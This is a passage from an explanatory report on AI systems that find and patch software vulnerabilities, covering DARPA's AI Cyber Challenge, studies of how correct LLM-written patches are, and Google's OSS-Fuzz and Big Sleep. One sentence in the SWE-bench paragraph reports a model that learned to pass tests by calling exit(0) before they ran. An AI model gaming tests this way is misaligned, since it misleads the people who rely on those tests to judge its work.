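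Team Atlanta credits RoboDuck, Theori's system, with three correct patches made from reading the code alone. However, only 20 of RoboDuck's 63 patches that counted were correct. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the wrong submissions came in bursts on a few challenges. The accuracy factor lowered Theori's score by about 16 points, and Theori missed second place by fewer than nine.

### Flaws found and patched

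The table combines figures from Zhang and colleagues and the Atlantis report by Kim and colleagues. Each team's number of correct patches is calculated from its submissions and accuracy rate.

| Team | System | Score | Flaws found | Correct patches | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | $39,600 |
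| Theori | RoboDuck | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | Artiphishell | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | $7,800 |

Together, the teams found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. Published percentages differ because the organisers later reduced their count of the planted flaws from 70 to 63. In August 2025, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, used the original count and gave 77 percent found and 61 percent patched. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now uses the revised count and gives 86 and 68 percent. That page describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but 43 is 68 percent of all 63 planted flaws and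 80 percent of the 54 found.

A project that ran only one of the systems would have done worse than these totals suggest. The table's counts of flaws found seem to include real flaws that the organisers had not planted. For example, FuzzingBrain's *Our Key Achievements* counts six such flaws among the team's 28. Even if all 43 flaws that Atlantis found had been planted, it would have missed 20 of the 63 planted flaws.

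DARPA also reported progress since the August 2024 semifinal, when the teams found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent. But the two rounds used different programs and rules. In the semifinal, a team could score for a patch only if it had its own proof of vulnerability (PoV), which held back systems that were better at patching flaws than at finding them.

The real flaws were an unplanned result of the search. Carney first reported 18, six in C and 12 in Java. The teams had patched 11 of those in Java and none in C, and the maintainers of systemd, a C project, had found and fixed one of the flaws themselves. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, of which teams patched 12, but did not explain the increase. Every team found at least one, and other teams also found four of FuzzingBrain's six. This suggests that similar systems often find the same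 flaws when they search the same code through the same harnesses, but attackers may search differently.

Results were weaker for the 13 static-analysis alerts, of which eight were genuine and five false. BugBuster classified ten correctly and Artiphishell nine. Atlantis wrongly accepted two of the false alerts because it had matched them to unrelated proofs of vulnerability.

### What a patch cost

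DARPA's best-known figure from the final is a cost of $152 "per successful task". One of the agency's directors gives this figure in the DARPA podcast *AIxCC* (2025) and compares it with the cost of a person's time. Carney's slides define a success as a proof of vulnerability, a patch, an assessed alert or a bundle, so one repaired flaw could count as several successes.

The figure of $152 per success probably includes duplicates as well. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which would pay for about 2,360 successes at that rate, but Zhang and colleagues list only 590 correct and incorrect submissions after removing duplicates. Lacrosse alone sent more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw.

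Dividing the $359,000 by the 43 planted flaws that the teams patched gives about $8,300 per flaw. This overstates the cost for a project running one system, since several teams often patched the same flaw. The table shows 99 correct patches, or about $3,600 each. Among the three highest-scoring teams, the cost per correct patch ranged from about $1,600 for Theori to $3,300 for Team Atlanta. These figures cover only computing and language models during the final. They exclude the judges' work checking patches and the cost of developing the systems, for which each finalist received $2 million.

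### What language models added

To see how much of this ordinary tools could have done, Zhang and colleagues ran a plain fuzzer on the same programs. They ran it three times on each harness, using 16 processor cores for up to six hours each time. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, or 34 of 63 overall. The comparison favours the fuzzer a little, because the researchers ran it only on harnesses they knew led to a planted flaw.

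The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. In one Java challenge, the dangerous code ran only after the program had URL-decoded the input. A fuzzer's random changes fail against this kind of encoding, as they do against the checksums in PNG files, but a model can write a script that produces correct input. Models also generated files in complicated formats, such as PDFs with embedded forms, and identified which function a program would call when the code named it only indirectly.

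Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, where a model could read a short code change and check it for new flaws. Directed fuzzing, a conventional technique, can also concentrate on changed code by favouring inputs that come closer to a chosen place in the program. But the two teams that used it found no flaw in the delta scans that the other teams had missed. Zhang and colleagues therefore credit the models' reasoning. Their inference is plausible but untested, because nobody ran the same CRS with and without its models.

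The reviewers also tested patching separately. A simple patching agent correctly repaired 31 of the 63 flaws when given a working proof of vulnerability for each, and the general-purpose coding agent Claude Code repaired 33. Both also wrote many plausible patches that experts judged wrong. The reviewers estimate that a cyber reasoning system that reliably ran just the plain fuzzer and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three.

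Several of the reviewers belonged to Team Atlanta, which helped fund the study with a gift. The reference fuzzer and the simple patching agent both come from the team's system, Atlantis. Others belonged to two rival teams and to Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the competition, and the reviewers had access to its full database. These ties call for more caution about the reviewers' praise for Team Atlanta's engineering than about their conclusion that a simple system could have placed third, because that conclusion is unfavourable to the winners' more elaborate techniques.

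### Why so many systems stopped

The scores are a poor guide to which approach finds the most bugs, because several systems broke down. Wireshark came with 47 harnesses of about 20 gigabytes each, so building it took roughly a terabyte of disk space. Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive until around the time Wireshark appeared, and scored little afterwards. A full disk is the most likely cause, but the logs are too incomplete to confirm it. Lacrosse's central scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered. BugBuster found almost as many flaws as Atlantis but lost most of the points for them because of a fault in how it submitted patches.

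The same thing nearly happened to Atlantis. Team Atlanta had configured it not to patch fuzzing harnesses, which it recognised by the word "fuzz" in the file's path. Hours before the deadline, a final test showed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names, so Atlantis might not have patched anything. The team corrected the line in time. The team had also built the three bug-finding systems to share as little as possible, so that one failure would not stop the others. Even so, Atlantis failed without warning on all the challenges based on POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files.

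Smaller mismatches also made the teams miss flaws that they had the means to find. One flaw in systemd caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but some systems tried it once and discarded the PoV. In shadowsocks, a tool for getting around internet censorship, five overflows were so similar that systems treated them as one.

The result of 54 out of 63 therefore understates what the techniques of 2025 could do. It is a better measure of what the systems did unattended, which matters more to a maintainer who wants to leave one running. Models have also improved since then, as the teams mostly used ones from the first half of 2025 or earlier, such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

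### The flaws that nobody found

Nine of the planted flaws escaped every team. The figures imply that the plain fuzzer caught two of these and that the other seven escaped it too.

Two were in curl, a program for transferring data over networks. Reaching one of them required an input that was encrypted with AES and further encoded. Models made small mistakes at each step, so the finished input was wrong. Giving the model a tool that checks each calculation might be enough to fix this.

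The other hard cases were in PDFBox, a Java library for reading PDF files, where one harness led to six flaws that made the program hang or run out of memory. After finding an input that caused a hang, the fuzzer kept hitting the same hang and never reached the deeper flaws. The systems also had trouble telling hangs apart, because they look much the same from outside. A CRS could have fixed the first flaw and continued with the repaired program, but no team tried this. The models of bug-finding assume that a fix doesn't affect the other bugs, but in PDFBox it would have made them easier to find. A scan that finds nothing new may therefore only mean that an old flaw is blocking the search.

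Patching was harder when there was no clear crash. The teams and the reference agents all failed to repair seven of the Java flaws, four of which were infinite loops. An overflow in C usually produces a report pointing to a line of code, but a program that hangs gives little indication of where the mistake is.

### Limits of planted flaws

A system that scores well on planted flaws might not find the same share of the flaws in real software. The organisers modelled the planted flaws on ones that people had already discovered, so the sample leaves out any kind that both people and tools tend to overlook. A few resembled hacking-contest puzzles, including backdoors marked with the word "flag", which an agent could fix just by deleting them.

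The competition also made the task easier by supplying harnesses, which much real code lacks. A planted flaw counted only if an input could reach it through a harness. The organisers included five challenges without one, among them the encryption library OpenSSL, but did not score them. A flaw also had to cause a crash, a hang or a sanitizer report, so a program that showed one user's data to another without triggering any of these would have gone undetected.

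Each system also searched each program only once, so the final provides no evidence on whether repeated scans find fewer and fewer bugs, which would distinguish Mozilla's view from Galois's. Nobody then attacked the patched programs to see how long it would take to find one of the remaining flaws.

### After the final

All seven teams released their systems as open source, as the rules required. More than half a year later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) described them as "largely unusable outside their original teams". Most still depended on the competition's cloud service, which no longer existed. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage. The components of each system also depended on each other so closely that a researcher could not combine one team's fuzzer with another's patching agent. The paper's verdict is too harsh for some of the systems,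 since Theori and FuzzingBrain had released standalone versions by then, and Trail of Bits has a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop.

DARPA offered each team up to $200,000, paid in increments of $10,000, to build its technology into software for critical infrastructure. Team Atlanta gave $2 million of its prize to Georgia Tech, partly to keep Atlantis running on open-source projects. *AIxCC Part 4* (2026), a podcast from the Linux Foundation's security group, OpenSSF, reports that by February 2026 teams had used their systems to find bugs in the Linux kernel and in CUPS, a widely used printing system.

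Chin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Atlantis, tried to remove the obstacles with a common framework called OSS-CRS. It runs different CRSs on one ordinary machine, limits each one's spending and lets them exchange inputs and patches. The researchers moved Atlantis's three bug-finding systems to it, which took one to about four days of work for each. They dropped some components but kept the main search methods.

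They then ran the result on eight open-source projects, with 16 processor cores, 24 hours and $50 of model credits for each. It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. The credits came to at most $40 per bug, not counting the machine or the researchers' time. The researchers reviewed every patch by hand before sending it to the maintainers. When they published their results, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs and confirmed a fourth, but had not yet replied to the other six reports.

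## Experiments on whether automated patches are correct

The OSS-CRS researchers had good reason to read every patch themselves. Several experiments have measured how many plausible patches are wrong, by running stricter tests or by having experts read the code.

### Why repair programs overfit

A repair program searches for any change that passes its checks, and the checks cover only a few inputs. Suppose the checks for `read_name` are the forty-letter file, which must no longer cause an overflow, and the Alice file, which must still work. Each of these lines would pass:

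```c
if (len > sizeof name || len > size - 1) return;
if (len > sizeof name) return;
if (len == 40) return;
if (len != 5) return;
```

Only the top line is correct. The line that compares with 40 still allows an overflow at 41, and the line below it rejects every name that doesn't have five letters. A faster search more often finds a patch that passes the checks, but the checks don't separate the correct patch from the others. A language model may be more likely to choose the correct patch because it was trained on programmers' usual fixes for such bugs, but the project then relies on the model rather than the checks for correctness.

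Researchers documented this problem years before language models wrote patches. GenProg, an early repair system, deleted statements or copied them from elsewhere in the same program until the tests passed. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the patches reported for GenProg and two similar systems. Most of the patches did not even produce the right output on the test inputs, but errors in the evaluation scripts had let them pass. The great majority were wrong and amounted to deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that could only delete code, and it produced at least as many correct patches as the earlier systems.

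*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) evaluated two repair tools by giving them one set of tests and judging their patches with a second, unseen set. The patches were unlikely to increase the share of unseen tests that a program passed. If a program already passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. However, novice programmers also overfitted their patches to the tests they were given, and the tools did no worse.

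Early tools for patching security flaws also had little success. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites an evaluation in which these tools produced a testable patch for about 20 percent of real vulnerabilities. Only about 44 percent of those patches fixed the flaw without breaking something else, so the tools repaired roughly one vulnerability in eleven.

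### Expert reading of the competition patches

Zhang and colleagues ran a more careful test of language models on the 63 planted flaws from DARPA's competition. They tried Claude Code and the simple patching agent from Atlantis, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model. Each agent could try up to three patches in each of three runs. Two experts read the plausible patches and judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 wrong (37.7 percent) and 26 of the simple agent's 57 (45.6 percent). The model credits cost about $120 for Claude Code and $222 for the simple agent, and checking the patches took a person-week for each agent.

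Some of the wrong patches only suppressed the symptom. When a flaw made a program loop forever, agents often added a fixed iteration limit instead of correcting the loop's exit condition. The program no longer hangs, but the limit may also cut off a long, valid document.

Other patches were incomplete. In systemd and libexif, a memory-management function left a pointer to memory that the program had already freed. Agents corrected the pointer in the code that called the function rather than in the function itself, so other code that calls it can still trigger the same error.

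A patch for Commons Compress, a Java library for archives, changed the program's normal behaviour. The patch was meant to fix a flaw that let an archive use symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, to reach outside its own directory. It replaced relative links with absolute paths, but it should only have checked where the links led. A link to `v2` might become a link to `/tmp/x/v2`, which stops working if the user moves the directory.

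Agents also introduced new bugs. One patch for systemd removed a call that releases memory, so the program leaked memory instead of crashing. In shadowsocks, an extra `break` statement made part of the encoding logic unreachable.

Some competing systems were more accurate than these two agents, but 16 percent of Atlantis's patches and 21 percent of Buttercup's were still wrong. Experts accepted all 11 of Artiphishell's patches. Zhang and colleagues think this probably reflects strict filtering and the particular flaws it patched, rather than a general solution to the problem.

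In their study of PatchIsland, the part of Atlantis that writes patches, Kim and colleagues examined 42 patches from the final. Of the 28 plausible patches for planted flaws, 27 were correct. Of the 14 patches for flaws that the organisers had not planted, 10 were plausible but wrong. The researchers attribute this to missing functional tests, since the organisers had designed tests only for the flaws they knew about. One wrong patch put an exception handler around a JSON parser, so the program returned nothing instead of crashing, but the fault inside the parser remained. A correct patch repaired a real infinite recursion in PDFBox and matched the maintainers' own fix except for a blank line.

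Fourteen patches are a small sample, but newly discovered flaws in ordinary projects are more like the flaws these patches addressed than the planted ones, because nobody has written tests for a previously unknown flaw. Kim and colleagues also report that PatchIsland produced plausible patches for 84 of 92 flaws in a separate laboratory test, but this figure doesn't show how many of the patches were correct.

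### Newer models on the same flaws

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeats the test on the 63 planted flaws with ten combinations of coding agent and newer model. The team read all 630 patches. The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 flaws, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test. About 20 percent of their plausible patches were wrong, down from 38 percent, but the weakest combination got about 40 percent wrong. The comparison probably understates the agents' improvement, because the team ran each combination only once, while the earlier result pooled three runs.

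The team sorted the 145 wrong patches by type of mistake, sometimes putting one patch in several groups. The most common mistake, found in 55 patches, was changing or breaking normal behaviour. The team also found 38 patches that treated the symptom rather than the cause, and 28 that added a check that was too weak.

A further 15 misunderstood which data an attacker controls. In Wireshark, many agents relied on a function that returns the length stated in a network packet. An attacker chooses that number, just as the maker of a file chooses the first byte in `read_name`. Another 15 used the wrong kind of protection. For a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, many agents allowed remote lookups only through approved protocols, but the correct repair was to disable the lookups entirely.

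### Harder flaws and stricter checks

The planted flaws included many textbook mistakes. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) concentrated on flaws whose cause lies far from the crash. They first tested agents on SEC-bench, an older benchmark of 300 publicly known flaws in C and C++. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the PoV in 97.3 percent of cases. The developers had fixed 92 of the flaws outside the functions active at the crash. In 64 percent of those cases, the agent patched one of the active functions and stopped the PoV.

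One such flaw is in mruby, a small implementation of the programming language Ruby. Its compiler translates a program into simpler instructions, which a virtual machine runs. If a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler must pack them into an array. A wrong constant made the compiler skip this step for certain calls with exactly 15 arguments. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as an array and read outside its memory.

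The developers corrected the packing condition in the compiler. An agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the value was an array. This stopped the PoV, but other routines that read arguments still lacked the check. If the value is an array, it passes the check, and the program then treats that array's contents as the full list of arguments and silently calculates the wrong answer.

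Agents may also have seen the published fixes in training. On average, 25 percent of the agents' patches on SEC-bench were nearly identical to the developers' own. This suggests the agents had seen the fixes but doesn't prove it, because there may be only one natural way to write a short bounds check. To reduce the risk, Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code. Their benchmark has 213 flaws from 32 projects, and they checked the reference patch for each flaw by hand.

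The table shows the percentage of flaws for which an agent's patch passed increasingly strict tests. OpenHands is an open-source coding agent.

| Agent and model | Stops the original PoV | Stops all related PoVs | Also preserves correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 59.2 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 58.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 56.8 |
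| Atlantis, both models | 92.0 | 70.9 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Stronger models have narrowed but not closed the gap between plausible and correct patches. Of the OpenHands patches that stopped the original PoV, 56 percent failed the stricter tests with GPT-5 and 41 percent failed with GPT-5.6 Sol. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw lifted Codex only from 59.2 to 61.5 percent. There were 67 flaws that none of the 11 agents in the full experiment could repair.

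These rates would be better for an average flaw, because the researchers chose flaws whose causes were far from the crash. However, a maintainer who receives a crash report usually doesn't know in advance whether the cause is nearby.

A study by the password-manager company 1Password found even lower success rates on six recently disclosed vulnerabilities. *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds* (Tarre, 2026) reports that 53.9 percent of 6,080 patches from ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 failed to fix the flaw, introduced a new one, or both. Only 26.0 percent were clean fixes. 1Password adds that about 20 percent fixed the flaw but changed the application's logic. The sample is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the patches covered only six vulnerabilities and success varied considerably among them. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch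 complex, novel vulnerabilities* explains that some prompts also mixed correct and incorrect information.

In other experiments, ordinary tests were enough to reject many patches. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) found 24.8 percent of security patches fully correct. Another 10.3 percent worked normally but remained insecure, and a project without a PoV might accept them. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers applications built on language models, 72.3 percent of patches passed only the security tests or only the functional tests. Many filtered model-generated text for suspicious words, such as database commands, but left the unsafe handling of that text in place.

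General coding benchmarks also reward patches for passing tests. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites a study of more than 20,000 programming tasks from SWE-bench, in which Llama 3.3 introduced about nine times as many new vulnerabilities as human developers. Functional tests alone were unlikely to catch these vulnerabilities. The ratio may not hold for current models, which are much stronger than Llama 3.3. The paper also cites a model that learned during training to pass tests by calling `exit(0)`, which ended the program before they ran.

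### What each countermeasure catches

Testing a patch against several PoVs catches incomplete repairs. To find more PoVs, Shen and colleagues used a fuzzer that follows the original PoV's path through the program, then departs from it at different branches. In ten minutes, it found a median of 33 new PoVs per flaw, compared with four for ordinary fuzzing. For the three strongest agents, 16 to 23 percent of the patches that stopped the original PoV failed against at least one related input.

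Fuzzing the patched program can also uncover memory errors that the patch introduced. Artiphishell fuzzed its patches for five minutes before submitting them. FuzzingBrain fuzzed only the patches for which it had no PoV, for 25 seconds. But a fuzzer that looks for crashes will not detect wrong colours in an image or a missing feature. In PatchBench, about 96 percent of patches caused no new sanitizer error on harmless inputs, so crash-seeking fuzzers would miss most of the damage to normal behaviour.

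Differential testing can detect such damage by running two versions of a program on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. Shen and colleagues compared each patched program with a version containing their reference patch. Without this comparison, the agents' average solve rate would have appeared 8.1 percentage points higher. The researchers read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this check, and every one was wrong.

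A maintainer with a new bug has no reference patch, though, and can only compare the repaired program with the old one. That comparison would wrongly count against the correct mruby repair, which changes some results because the old ones were wrong. Differential testing also depends on which inputs people try. Shen and colleagues read Codex patches that had passed every automatic check and found that 7.1 percent of them left part of the underlying flaw in place.

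A language model used as a judge can flag a patch as possibly wrong without an input that exposes the mistake. In the 2026 test, Team Atlanta had a model choose among several plausible patches for the same flaw. The patches it chose were usually better than those of the best individual agent, but adding more than three candidates did not reliably improve the results. A clean repair may be easier to recognize next to a convoluted one, but the judge cannot choose a correct patch if all the candidates are wrong. Models may also make the same mistake, such as trusting the length a packet claims to have.

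Human reviewers can use knowledge that appears in neither the tests nor the code, but they are slow and do not always agree. Team Atlanta's reviewers left four entries as disputed. Developers make mistakes too, and Shen and colleagues discarded some flaws because the official fix had missed the cause. In the 1Password study, an attempted patch and its automatic checks cost $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude. 1Password notes that these figures exclude the work of confirming that the flaw is gone and the application still behaves as intended. If an expert has to read each patch, automated patching therefore saves a project much less than these prices suggest.

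### Proving that nothing else changed

A proof could replace some of this review by showing that a patch changes the program's behaviour only on the inputs that caused the problem. Let *B* be the set of bad files for `read_name`, and let old(f) and new(f) be what the function shows for file *f* before and after the patch. The proof has to establish two statements:

for every file f outside B: new(f) = old(f)

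for every file f in B: new(f) = nothing

Unlike differential testing, this covers every file, but someone has to define *B* and the correct response to it, which is already part of writing a specification. If *B* contains only the files whose first byte is greater than 16, the sixteen-byte check satisfies both statements. The old and new functions agree on the two-byte file because both leak nine bytes. This mistake is exposed only if *B* also includes files that are shorter than their first byte indicates.

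For memory errors, much of that definition can come from a general rule that *B* contains every input that makes the old program access memory it shouldn't. A rule like this is not enough for mruby, where some inputs produce a wrong answer without breaking any memory rule, so someone has to specify how Ruby should handle the arguments. For the archive library plexus-utils, the specification would have to define when a file is inside a directory, which the maintainers' first check got wrong.

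Shen and colleagues drew on SPIDER and VeriBin, two earlier methods that set conditions for a safe patch, but considered those conditions too restrictive for valid security repairs. A correct fix may need to change results or accept inputs that the old program mishandled.

Even so, proving that a patch is safe in this sense should require much less specification than proving the whole program correct, because the old code defines the behaviour outside *B*. But this means the patch must also preserve any undiscovered flaws outside *B*.

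## OSS-Fuzz, Big Sleep and CodeMender in use at Google

Google launched its fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz in 2016. DARPA's competition lasted about 143 hours, but OSS-Fuzz has searched some programs for many years, so its record shows what happens when automatic searching continues for that long. Google has since added language models to the service, first to write harnesses and then to write patches. It has also built Big Sleep, an agent that looks for flaws, and CodeMender, an agent that repairs them.

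### How OSS-Fuzz works

To join OSS-Fuzz, a project needs harnesses, build instructions and a few project details. Google's machines then build the current version every day, run it with several fuzzers and sanitizers, and save useful inputs for the next run. When an input causes a crash, the service reports the crash to the maintainers. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, by Ding and Le Goues, examined 23,907 bugs from 316 projects and concluded that the service often finds bugs quickly and that developers often fix them quickly.

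After five months, OSS-Fuzz had 47 projects, in which Google counted 264 possible vulnerabilities. Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023) reports that by August 2023, when Google had only begun to try language models, the service had helped to find and fix over 10,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page gives a total of over 13,000 by May 2025. These totals average roughly 125 vulnerabilities a month up to August 2023 and 140 a month afterwards.

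The service as a whole was therefore not running out of flaws to find. But new projects joined during those years, and developers kept changing existing ones, so the totals don't show whether any one program was becoming safer.

*An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) tracks 342 individual C and C++ projects from 2016 to 2024. In the first days after someone updates a harness, the fuzzers find a burst of bugs. After that, they find a fairly constant number per thousand lines of changed code, even if nobody updates the harness again. This fits the equilibrium in which searchers find bugs about as fast as developers add them, but it doesn't prove it, because some of the later finds may be old bugs that took the fuzzers a long time to reach.

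The results may also not apply to other software. Someone had to write harnesses for each of these projects, and Google pays rewards for harnesses that cover at least half the code. Programs that nobody has time to maintain may well be in worse condition.

### Code the fuzzers never reach

In 2023 OSS-Fuzz covered only about 30 percent of a project's code on average. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives several examples of bugs it missed. In December 2024 a GitHub security researcher discovered 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, which plays media files on many Linux desktops. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing GStreamer for seven years, but with only two active harnesses, compared with 139 for OpenSSL, and they reached about 19 percent of GStreamer's code.

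Good average coverage can also hide untested code. OSS-Fuzz covers about 60 percent of Poppler, a library that displays PDF files. Evince, a Linux document viewer that uses Poppler, still had a flaw that let attackers take over a computer if the user opened a malicious file. The flaw was in DjVuLibre, a library for an older document format. Evince included DjVuLibre by default, but the OSS-Fuzz build of Poppler did not.

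Fuzzing can stop working without anyone noticing. Görz and colleagues report that curl's fuzzing was ineffective for about a year, starting at the end of 2022, when OpenSSL stopped compiling in curl's fuzzing build. Some harnesses still worked, so the build as a whole did not fail. Across the 342 projects, 18 percent of the daily coverage reports were missing, mostly because of broken builds. Harnesses that still compiled usually kept their coverage, which suggests that breakage is a bigger problem than gradual ageing.

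A fuzzer can miss bugs even in code it reaches. In an example from the GitHub article, a web server divides by 4,312 minus a number the visitor supplies. The fuzzer ran that line 1,910 times without trying 4,312, the one value that makes the program divide by zero. Other bugs take too much data or time to trigger. One in the XML library libxml2 appears only with inputs of more than two gigabytes, while many fuzzers limit inputs to about one megabyte.

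Many flaws never cause a crash. NOVA, an AI system from the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects. According to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs*, only 8 percent were of types that fuzzers handle well. Many of the rest were faults such as missing permission checks. The company had not named any of the affected projects, so outsiders could not check these figures.

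### How a language model writes a harness

Writing harnesses by hand is slow, so in 2023 Google began to test whether a language model could do it. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) describes a process that imitates a developer's work:

1. A tool called Fuzz Introspector picks a promising function that the existing harnesses hardly test.
2. The model receives the function's source code, the code that calls it, the relevant data types and existing tests. It then writes a harness. Without this context, models tend to invent missing details.
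3. Google's software compiles the harness. If that fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again. In one case it had used a data type that the library does not contain.
4. The software runs the harness briefly. An immediate crash usually means that the harness itself is wrong. A harness for the database SQLite tried to open data in a table that did not exist, and the model added a command to create the table.
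5. The fuzzer runs for longer. If it finds a crash, the model reads the crash report and the code, and judges whether the project or the harness is at fault.

In the 2023 experiment, the model's first harnesses did not compile. After Google improved the prompts, code coverage of the sample projects rose by between 1.5 and 31 percentage points. Coverage of tinyxml2, a small XML library, rose from 38 to 69 percent. Google estimated that matching this by hand would take a person at least a day for tinyxml2 and several years for all OSS-Fuzz projects.

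By November 2024, the model's harnesses had added more than 370,000 lines of coverage in 272 projects. They had also found 26 new vulnerabilities, all in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. Ecosyste.ms' *google/oss-fuzz-gen*, a copy of the harness project's page from September 2025, lists 30 bugs, 19 of them out-of-bounds reads.

These numbers are small beside the 11,000 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had helped to fix by then. Up to 2025, nearly all of the service's finds came from ordinary harnesses. The model-written harnesses matter because they reached bugs that the ordinary ones had missed for years. In cJSON, a library for reading data files, a model-written harness found a vulnerability in a function that already had its own harness. Two harnesses can run the same lines with different settings and so expose different bugs.

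Google's most impressive coverage figure, an increase of about 7,000 percent in one project, from 77 lines to 5,434, is partly a result of how Google counts coverage. The old harnesses had compiled only 210 lines of that project, so most of the increase came from code they had never included.

### The OpenSSL flaw CVE-2024-9143

The best-known of the 26 vulnerabilities is CVE-2024-9143 in OpenSSL. Some forms of elliptic-curve cryptography calculate with polynomials whose coefficients are all 0 or 1, and use a fixed "field polynomial" to keep the results short. This polynomial must have a constant term, such as the 1 in x³ + x + 1, because otherwise it is divisible by x and cannot define a field. Some of OpenSSL's low-level functions accepted polynomials without a constant term, and could then read or write outside an array.

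Google reported the flaw on 16 September 2024, and OpenSSL published a fix by Viktor Dukhovni, a human developer, on 16 October. Google believes the flaw had probably been there for two decades and that no existing harness could have found it.

OpenSSL (2024) rated the flaw's severity as low. An application would be vulnerable only if it accepted the polynomial from an untrusted source in an unusual format, because the standard format used in certificates cannot express the bad values. OpenSSL therefore left the fix for its next regular release. The rating is open to dispute, since an attacker might be able to run code in an affected application. On the oss-sec mailing list, Christopher Kunz (2024) pointed out that SUSE, a Linux distributor, had rated the same flaw 7.0 out of 10.

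The harness found this flaw because it called the functions directly, with values that real applications rarely pass. Because applications rarely pass such values, the flaw was probably not much use to attackers. Trying to prove that these functions stay within the bounds of their arrays would also have exposed it.

Google's own analysis found that vulnerabilities discovered with AI were more likely to let attackers run code remotely, according to the SecurityWeek article *Google* (Kovacs, 2026). Some of that difference may come from which code researchers choose to examine with their tools.

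### Crashes caused by the harness

A harness written by a model can also crash a program that has no bug. Suppose a harness for the fully repaired `read_name` passes it the two-byte file but gives the size as 100. The function checks the length against 100, accepts it and reads beyond the end of the file. The sanitizer reports a real memory error, but the only bug is in the harness.

Google's model detected a mistake of this sort in its harness for snappy, a compression library. The harness had released memory that snappy still needed. But in November 2024 Google did not yet trust the model to sort crashes without human review, and thought the unreviewed results probably contained more real vulnerabilities. *SAFuzz* (2026), a paper on testing AI-written code, says that the harnesses from Google's framework are generic and often cause false crashes.

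Other researchers have had similar trouble with their tools. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) traces many false crashes to harnesses that call functions before the library is ready or give them impossible arguments. In *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026), the researchers classified 81 crashes and found that harnesses caused 44 and real bugs caused 37. OpenSSL still adopted one of the rewritten harnesses, which covered 2.64 times as many code branches as the original.

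The same researchers tested whether more harnesses would find more bugs. They had ranked the targets in each project by how dangerous the code looked, and fuzzing the top five in each had found bugs in five projects. They then wrote harnesses for the next five targets in each of those five projects and fuzzed them, also for ten hours. These 25 harnesses found no new memory-safety crashes. The researchers conclude that they had found practically everything findable, which is a bold claim because a different tool or a run longer than ten hours might have found more.

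### Big Sleep

Big Sleep, built by Google DeepMind and Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, uses a language model to read source code, identify possible flaws and test for them. It does not need a harness to begin its search. Its first publicly known find, in November 2024, was a memory error in SQLite. TechRadar's *One of Google's "big AI" projects uncovered some serious security threats* reports that repeated fuzzing had missed the error and that the developers fixed it the same day, before it reached a public release. Google called the find the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software.

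In 2025 Google announced that its threat-intelligence team had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw, and that Big Sleep had helped to locate it, again in SQLite. The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* identifies the flaw as CVE-2025-6965 and quotes Google as saying it was "only known to threat actors".

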